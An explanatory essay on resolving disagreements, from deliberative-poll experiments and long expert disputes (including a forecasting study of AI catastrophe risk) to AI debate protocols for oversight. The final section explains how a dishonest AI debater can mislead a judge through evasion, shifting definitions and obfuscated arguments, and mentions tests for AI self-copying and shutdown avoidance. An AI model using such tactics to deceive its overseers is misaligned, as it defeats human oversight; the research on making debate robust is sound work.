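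Who is in a group matters more when the rules for discussion are weak. In *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) randomly assigned Labour and Conservative supporters in Britain to online groups that were either all from their own party or mixed. The groups discussed a new policy on immigration and asylum, without strong deliberative norms. People in single-party groups ended up more polarised than those in mixed groups, both over the policy and in their feelings about the parties, though the effect on feelings came from Labour supporters.

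These experiments suggest that rules and moderators are the main reason groups don't polarise, and that mixed membership is much of the reason opponents move closer. They don't separate the effect of the written rules from the effect of the person who enforces them, which would be useful to know before replacing that person with an AI moderator. Briefing materials seem to have little effect by themselves. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. None of these experiments compares groups that must reach a verdict with groups that needn't, so the effect of leaving out the verdict remains unknown.

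### Agreeing on what the question is

Discussion can also produce meta-agreement, which the library committee reached when its members came to see their choice as being about the size of the fine. Suppose nine people must decide whether to close a small airport, keep it as it is or expand it. The table lists their rankings from best to worst.

| People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
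| 3 | close, keep, expand | close, keep, expand |
| 3 | keep, expand, close | keep, expand, close |
| 3 | expand, close, keep | expand, keep, close |

Before the discussion, closing beats keeping by six votes to three, keeping beats expanding by six to three, and expanding beats closing by six to three. Like the library committee at first, the group has no stable choice. This is because the last three people think a half-used airport is worse than either a bigger one or none. During the discussion, they come to see the question as how much airport the town should have, and decide that a small one is better than none. They still prefer to expand it, but keeping it now beats both alternatives by six to three, so the group has a stable choice.

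With three options, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks one of the options last, because that option can sit in the middle of the line. Researchers measure how close a group is to being single-peaked by the largest share of its members who fit the same line. In the example, the share rises from six in nine to nine in nine, while the number of people who favour each option stays the same.

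In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean published the full results of their search for this effect in deliberative polls. The move towards single-peaked preferences was larger on issues that had received little public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. People generally did not come to favour the same option, so the move was not a by-product of such agreement.

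Those results compare people before and after a whole event, so conversations at home or reading beforehand might have caused part of the change. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, addressed this by running an experiment inside a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns before they discussed expanding the airport, and the other half did the reverse, so halfway through, each half could serve as a comparison for the other. Discussion had little effect on the airport issue, which was already prominent locally, and a much larger effect on revenue-sharing. The sample was small, at 133 people according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. Still, both studies suggest that discussion does least to organise people's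 preferences on questions they have already argued about, which are the ones most likely to stall.

Simon Niemeyer and three colleagues proposed another measure in 2023, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. The researchers then compare how similar each pair's ratings are with how similar the pair's rankings are. If Ines and Tom both care most about access for poorer families, but one would scrap the fine and the other would keep it, they lower the index. If they weigh the considerations differently and rank the options differently, they raise it, because their disagreement follows from their reasons. A group can therefore score highly even if its members still disagree about which option is best.

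The index rose in the great majority of the 19 forums Niemeyer and his colleagues analysed. It rose most where the organisers had first spent time building the group and establishing how its members should treat each other. The index measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions, so a group could score well with mistaken reasons. It is still useful to a mediator, because a low score may mean that some people disagree about the options for reasons they haven't yet stated.

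### Wording and contrary evidence

People who can't choose the rules of an argument or who takes part can still choose their wording. In 2020, Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues published a study of "conversational receptiveness", or language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. They had people rate replies for receptiveness and trained a program to identify the wording that led to those ratings. Receptive replies acknowledge what the other person said, hedge, and point out areas of agreement. Unreceptive ones contain more negations and more words of explanation, such as "because" and "therefore". Tom could say "I see that the £14 debt kept that family away, and I'd like them back too, but some people may need a fine to remind them" instead of "No, fines work because people hate losing money."

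Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively at the start of a discussion were less likely to receive a personal attack later. This fits De Kock and Vlachos's finding that disputes with more hedging escalated less often, but both results could arise because people write more politely in disputes that are milder to begin with. Yeomans and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment where they taught some writers a short recipe for receptive wording. Readers who disagreed with these writers found them more desirable to work with in future and their messages more persuasive.

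A message that seems persuasive may not change its reader's mind. The evidence that receptive wording keeps people talking is stronger than the evidence that it changes their positions, and people can politely repeat the same arguments. Receptive wording could still help indirectly if it keeps the two sides talking long enough to find a crux.

In a study published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. On average, people moved towards the facts, including when the facts embarrassed their own side. Wood and Porter were looking for the backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it, but none of the corrections reliably backfired. Their study was much larger than the experiments that made the effect well known, which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. In one of those, conservatives who read a correction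 stating that Iraq had possessed no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. People sometimes avoid presenting contrary evidence because they fear this effect.

Fishkin and colleagues still gave the risk of backfire as one reason to bring voters together instead of just sending them information. Their evidence from earlier polls doesn't support that fear, since people who received only information barely moved in either direction. A better reason for caution is that people can accept a correction without changing the opinion that their mistaken belief seemed to support. In other experiments by Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, corrections of Donald Trump's statements made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but hardly affected their opinion of him. Tom might accept that books come back just as promptly without a fine, and still support the fine because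 he thinks it's fair. If he and Ines both noticed that they were now arguing about fairness, they would have made progress.

### After people go home

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes or hours of the discussion. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later, during a bitter election campaign (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). The participants' views on the 26 divisive proposals had moved a long way back towards where they started, and the weekend's effect appeared to have vanished when they were compared with the control group.

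Participants and controls still differed in their voting intentions a year after the event. Participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, and controls by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater engagement with politics, which they think the weekend prompted. They also argue that it doesn't matter much if opinions revert, because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think when they have just considered an issue properly. That argument is reasonable for a government that wants advice soon, but less reassuring for a mediator whose clients have to live with each other for months afterwards.

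Group decisions can revert even faster. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, a recent laboratory experiment with 216 people, participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Deliberation moved the divisions towards a fair split in both like-minded and mixed groups, whether the group had to be unanimous or took the middle proposal. Selfish members of mixed groups gave up the most. The effect disappeared when participants went back to deciding alone, so the groups had reached closure without lasting convergence in their members' own choices.

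That experiment at least gave people something to lose. In most of the others, strangers talked for between one minute and a weekend about questions their group had no power to decide, then wrote their answers on a private form. They had nothing to lose by changing an answer. Tom would have to change his answer in front of Ines, after years on the same committee, and a scientist may have to give up a theory that made them well known.

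## Case studies of long disputes between experts

Well-informed people sometimes argue for years over a question on which they have staked their reputations. Some have tried to settle such a dispute by first agreeing on a procedure with their opponents. The table shows three such attempts and one argument without an agreed procedure. Neither side adopted the other's view in any of the four cases.

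| Dispute | Design | Duration | Movement | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe from AI | 22 people look for cruxes, with moderators | 8 weeks | Slight | None |
| Theories of consciousness | Rivals agree on predictions, and neutral laboratories test them | About 7 years | Neither camp gave up its theory | Joint publication, but the dispute continues |
| Origin of COVID-19 | Two sides argue before judges for money | About 15 hours of debate | None between the debaters | A verdict |
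| Sudden progress in AI | Blog posts and a live debate | 2008 to 2011 | Little | It lapsed, and others reframed it |

### Looking for cruxes about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views carry out a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method out of frustration with scholars who talked past each other. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the two sides identify exactly where they differ, agree on what evidence would resolve the disagreement, jointly gather that evidence, and publish it whoever turns out to be right.

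In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In video calls, pairs from opposite camps summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

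The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but much of that change had little to do with the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation, since each group could list most of the other's best arguments. However, one reader of FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

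The groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

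### How to calculate the value of a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe given a "yes". Together with the participant's original forecast, these figures determine the chance of catastrophe given a "no".

The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show a certain dangerous behaviour by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her uncertainty at probability *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when she is certain and greatest at 50%. With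 logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.2173 now, and would be 0.2575 after a "yes" and 0.1887 after a "no". The average of the last two, weighted by her chances of each answer, is 0.2128, so she expects the answer to remove about 2% of her uncertainty. This is similar to the value of the concerned group's best questions.

The value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question should reduce a disagreement between two people. The question that scored highest was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows the forecasts of the median pair, under their aliases.

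| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts in the top row into a 22% chance by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives an average gap of 21.7 points, 1.0 less than the current 22.7. The published reduction is 1.2 points because the study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it falls by 5.35%, and 5.35% of 22.7 is 1.2.

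If testers found the abilities, Blake's and Yael's forecasts would move further apart. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which testers don't find them and Yael becomes less worried. Yael doesn't expect to become less worried on average. Yael sees a 31.5% chance of a forecast of 30.5 and a 68.5% chance of a forecast of 19.4, which average to the original 22.9. The same must hold for any consistent forecaster, because someone who expects to lower their estimate later should lower it now. We should therefore expect the gap to shrink only if the abilities are less likely to appear than Yael thinks. A crux brings two people's forecasts closer when they disagree about how it will turn out but agree on what each result would mean.

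A single question can remove most of a large disagreement, though FRI suggests this is unlikely. In another of the study's examples, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Learning whether that growth happened would remove 99% of their disagreement. The real participants had no such question, because their disagreement was spread over many points and over events long after 2030.

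Many questions also mattered to only one camp, as Newton's experiment with light did. Both camps saw a 5% chance that experts would agree on a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human aims. If that happened, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own peers (other superforecasters for the sceptics, alignment researchers for the concerned) would change their minds.

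Better cruxes may exist. *Conditional Trees*, another FRI study, used structured interviews with experts to develop questions. Those resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But informative questions may not help an outsider understand why people disagree. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* calls the collaboration the best attempt at explaining forecasts, but its author still couldn't use the cruxes to improve a model of the world.

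### Forecasts that have since come due

The collaboration followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists discussed threats to humanity for four months. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by events soon. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

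Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. For example, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

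This should make the sceptics less confident in their timelines, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that society would contain the danger. In 2026, FRI also began asking a standing panel the same questions repeatedly, starting with one about AI's effect on society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Repeated surveys could show whether people who weren't persuaded by arguments change their minds in response to events.

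### Rival theories of consciousness

The two sides in the dispute over consciousness could run experiments instead of waiting for events. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system, taken as a whole, affect one another, and its supporters locate it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories began planning a joint test in 2018. They registered their predictions in advance, and laboratories committed to neither theory collected the data. The group, the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Nature* in April 2025.

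The researchers showed 256 people images such as faces and letters while recording their brain activity. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared. Their rivals had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. The researchers mostly found neither, although some of each theory's other predictions were correct.

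Neither camp had to give up its theory. A workspace theorist can say that participants may have stopped paying attention before the image disappeared, and a supporter of integrated information can say that the recordings missed the synchrony. Both explanations are possible, but would be more convincing if the theorists had listed them beforehand as reasons the test might fail. In September 2023, after the group had presented early results, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, a charge that brain recordings cannot settle.

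One part of the dispute ended in June 2023, when the neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded a bet to the philosopher David Chalmers and gave him a case of wine. In 1998 Koch, who later became a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, had bet that researchers would find the neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. The bet had a deadline, and conceding it didn't require Koch to abandon a theory.

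Other adversarial collaborations have ended in similar ways. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would take part in another. Many valued learning when each side's theory holds, which is a form of progress without agreement on a winner. For instance, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,181 people to find out whether conservatives or extremists, if either, are slower to update on evidence, and the rival researchers jointly concluded that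 the answer depends on the question.

All 29 scholars came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is. It also relies on the scholars' memories of changing their minds.

### A verdict on the origin of COVID-19

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, which uses probability calculations to answer disputed questions. It concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory and offered to bet $100,000 on this. Peter Miller, who thought the virus had passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, took the bet. Neither man was a virologist, but both had studied the evidence closely. They agreed on two judges with scientific training and debated in three long video sessions. In February 2024, both judges decided in Miller's favor.

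Much of the argument concerned the early cases clustered around the market. Miller took the cluster as evidence that the outbreak started there. Wilf answered that the virus had already been circulating and the market was only the first place it spread widely enough to attract attention.

Rootclaim lost the money but did not change its conclusion. It said the judges had reasoned incorrectly about probabilities, and that live debate favors whoever can recall more details on the spot. Miller continued to defend the market origin and the verdict. The wider dispute continued too, and in January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely.

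The blogger Scott Alexander compared six people's calculations of the odds and found that they spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Such differences arise easily when people multiply many separate judgements. If two people differ by a factor of three on each of ten pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, their overall odds differ by a factor of about 59,000. If they then agreed on one of the ten, they would still differ by a factor of nearly 20,000.

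The judges could still reach a verdict, but nobody has an answer key that would show whether it was correct.

### Sudden progress in AI

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely, because an AI that improves its own design also becomes better at improving it. Hanson expected many firms to advance together by trading with and copying one another, as firms had in the past. They debated again in person in 2011 and still didn't agree, although both knew the agreement theorems and Hanson had co-written a paper on whether disagreements are honest.

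*Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution*, a post by a member of the team behind the forum LessWrong, says that their debate never really resolved. It credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with later reframing the question so that some people stopped talking past each other. In 2018 Christiano asked whether the world economy would double in size over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People who say yes expect a "slow" takeoff, though it would still be far faster than any growth in history. The reframing produced some agreement about what the disagreement was, because people could now argue about the same graph.

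In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky took up the argument and looked for near-term predictions on which they differed. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI did reach that standard, so an onlooker who had trusted both models of AI progress equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky's by at least two to one. That is useful evidence, but not much after 13 years of argument. Someone who had started at fifty to one against Yudkowsky's model would still be at about twenty-five to one against it.

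### Double crux in practice

Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for something like a double crux, which CFAR teaches people to find in a series of steps:

1. Choose a disagreement that both people want to resolve.
2. Restate it concretely enough that both know what they are disagreeing about.
3. Have each person list their own cruxes, then compare the lists for one that they share and disagree about.
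4. Have each person imagine learning that they were wrong about this crux, and check that they really would change their mind.
5. Repeat the process with the crux as the new disagreement.

The FRI project is the closest thing to a large trial of double crux outside CFAR's workshops, but it had no comparison group that argued without looking for cruxes. It was also designed to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030, while a pair using double crux may be able to settle theirs by looking up the answer.

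The *Karate Kid* post describes pairs of people who try double crux for 20 hours and still each feel that the other is missing the point. It gives several reasons why such disagreements can take years to resolve. Explaining a complicated view may take 30 hours, and people seldom set aside more than four at a time. A listener may understand an explanation at once but believe it only after seeing examples over the next year. A bad first explanation can put people off a good one later. Some people also can't comfortably change their minds until those around them do.

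Commenters on the post offered less forgiving explanations. One argued that people have no incentive to resolve disagreements, and often disguise conflicts over aims as conflicts over methods. Another said that a month of debate without progress shows that the process is broken or that someone isn't trying. These explanations are compatible with the post's, and readers of a transcript could rarely tell which applied, because someone who needs a year to absorb an idea looks much like someone who isn't trying.

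Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's research institute, took a different position in a 2023 post, "Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me". Even the *Karate Kid* post concedes that years of effort may not be worthwhile unless the two people are building something together. That seems a sensible test, because two researchers can each pursue their own approach and see which works, but Ines and Tom must set a single fine for the library. Onlookers may also benefit from such efforts, as they did from Christiano's reframing.

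### What the disputes have in common

The disputants rarely had one crux. Unlike Alice and Bob, real experts had usually built their views from many judgements, so answering one question changed little. Such disputes can persist without a deep disagreement about values. *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast conversations about AI risk, notes that the speakers remain divided even though they all want to avoid catastrophe and want AI to benefit humanity.

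People also disputed the tests. Rootclaim objected to the format of the debate, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report asked what "avoiding shutdown" meant in its best crux. It could mean that an AI starts a new copy when someone switches one off, or that it does something much harder, such as breaking into secure computing clusters. People can also draw opposite conclusions from a result that nobody disputes. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) describes a METR chart in which the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months. Some people extrapolated it to month-long tasks by 2030. Others pointed out that the chart's threshold for completing a task was a 50% success rate, and that it covered only isolated software and reasoning problems.

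Reputation probably matters too, although we can't tell how much from these cases. Koch and Yudkowsky had spent years defending their views in public. But the anonymous participants in the FRI project hardly changed their minds either, so fear of public embarrassment can't be the whole explanation.

These cases are weak evidence about disputes in general. They are well known partly because they lasted, while disputes that experts settle in a short conversation leave no record. FRI chose its participants because they disagreed strongly. The collaboration on AI risk and the exchange about sudden progress are partly the same dispute, so they don't count as two independent cases. To estimate how often experts reach agreement, researchers would have to choose disputes before anyone knew how they would end and follow all of them, including the ones that people abandoned.

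## Debate protocols for overseeing AI and the arguments they cannot settle

Someone who has to approve an AI system's answer needs a decision now and can't wait through years of argument between experts. AI debate avoids this delay by not requiring the two sides to agree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, whose rules narrow a large dispute to one small claim that the judge can check.

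### One path through a tree of arguments

Both models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In an example from the paper, someone asks where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it thinks nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure isn't enough to end it, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

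All the possible statements and replies form a tree, and a debate follows a single path through it, so nobody discusses Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska. Under this rule, Tom would have lost the argument about library fines as soon as he brought up the weekend staff.

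One path can represent the whole tree if both players are strong, much as an amateur can watch one game between two Go professionals and learn which is probably better. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where it holds.

They also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range too large for the judge to count. The table applies their method to a small case. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. In each round, she has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob challenges one half.

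| Round | Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How she divides it | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice eventually has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't remove it, because when two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. The judge only has to check four additions and one number. Each extra round doubles the range, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million numbers.

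### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, to describe how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer. They model the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence the judge can check, the judge can answer questions in NP. With a debate of polynomially many turns, the judge can answer questions in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

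The proof is short because it uses a known fact about PSPACE. Any yes-or-no question in that class can be rewritten as whether Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on, until a polynomial-time check returns "yes". This is the same as asking whether Alice can force a win in a debate that the check decides. If both sides play perfectly, she therefore wins exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

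The theorem assumes perfect play, a judge who applies the check without error, and debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Bob has to know the true count in each half to challenge the right one. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Trials with human debaters

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials in which people played the debaters and the judge. One debater argued for the correct answer to a tricky physics question and the other for a wrong one. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. Because the researchers changed the rules whenever they found a way for the dishonest debater to win, the trials show how debates can fail but not how often they would.

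At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive and steering the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers responded by having each side list its claims and its objections to the other's, and confining the next round to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters could then shift the meaning of their terms. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She claims that three are "between 0 and 5" and two are "between 5 and 10". If Bob challenges the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. She can defend either claim alone, but together they count 5 twice. A judge would find such a shift harder to spot in a phrase such as "the displacement due to the iceberg", which has several reasonable meanings.

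The remedy was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which claim is now under challenge. If the copies all give the same definition, the opponent can attack whichever claim is false under that definition. If they give different definitions, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from the class PSPACE to the class NEXP, where even a correct argument may be exponentially long.

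The trials also showed that debates could loop. If a random draw decided which debater chose the next claim to examine, the dishonest one could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge understood. The researchers' solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim, and to end the debate when neither was willing to do so.

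### Errors that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments with so many steps that no party can efficiently find the faulty one. Suppose the dishonest debater presents a proof of 1,000 steps, one of which is faulty. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the honest debater has to pick one step, the chance of picking the faulty one is 1 in 1,000. Halving the proof repeatedly doesn't help, because it takes about ten rounds to reach a single step, and the chance of guessing the right half ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The judge will almost certainly examine a sound step and decide for the dishonest debater.

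Now suppose the honest debater presents a correct proof of 1,000 steps, and the dishonest one insists there must be an error somewhere. The judge sees nearly the same thing as before: a long proof, a debater who trusts it, another who doesn't, and a step that turns out to be sound. The judge will accept false conclusions by always trusting the proof, or reject true ones by always trusting the doubter.

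Long arguments aren't always a problem. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 200 steps are wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has about an 89% chance of finding an error in a false argument. But if one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion false, a false argument may contain only one error, and ten random checks would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify themselves, which cover a far smaller class of problems than PSPACE.

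Human experts are often in the honest debater's position. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in their answers to many more questions than they could argue step by step to a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach is wrong without being able to say why. Someone who reads a probability calculation about the origin of COVID-19 that multiplies dozens of estimates may be sure the result is absurd but unable to say which estimate is wrong. If both sides present such calculations, each can sense an error in the other's but can do little except repeat that there must be one. In a transcript, this looks like stonewalling, although an honest doubter could name something that would settle the matter, such as an independent recalculation.

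In other trials, people debated how to interpret a text, including whether it implied something that it didn't state. Debaters often couldn't say why they read it as they did, because their readings came from prior expectations and many small cues of style and word choice, some of which they weren't aware of. Even when they could identify the evidence, it might be ten quotations that each supported a reading only weakly. A debate that examines only one quotation doesn't suit such evidence.

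### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to stop breaking claims into parts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own calculation is short.

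Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to breaking claims into parts but gave the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
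4. They repeat the process with that sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Bob no longer has to find the error in the faulty 1,000-step proof. He can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right, which means he expects one error but doesn't know where it is. Alice has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the error is either. Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

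But Bob can do the same to a correct proof. Alice would then have to convince the judge that a step is certain rather than 99.9% likely, and few human judgements are that precise. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win only when her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims would not change whether the main claim is true. She needs to find only one stable way of dividing her claim, but if there is none, she may lose even though she is right.

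Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the safer way to fail. Even without stability, an honest Bob can defeat false arguments on average, using about as much computation as Alice. The researchers also argue that people should distrust any argument that depends on combining many imprecise judgements very precisely. In their example, Alice has written a large piece of software, and Bob suspects a bug but can't find it. He can give her claims low probabilities, and she then needs enough tests to make a strong case overall, even if he doubts each one.

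The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. The corrected definition uses the probability of each sub-claim by itself, instead of its probability given other sub-claims.

### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one at random to examine, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument.

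For example, suppose Alice defends a statistical method by claiming that two thirds of the published papers on it are correct and endorse it, and both sides have agreed that a majority would be enough. If her conclusion is false, at most half of the papers are correct and endorse the method, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of them. Those are all among the papers she counted as support, so Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random, without knowing which are bad, and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error. But if Alice claims that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

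Li and colleagues' measure of sensitivity is 4 in the first case. It is 1,000 for a proof that needs every one of its 1,000 steps, which matches the honest debater's 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the faulty step. When sub-claims have sub-claims of their own, the sensitivities of the levels multiply. With three levels of sensitivity 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie in one debate, and about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims.

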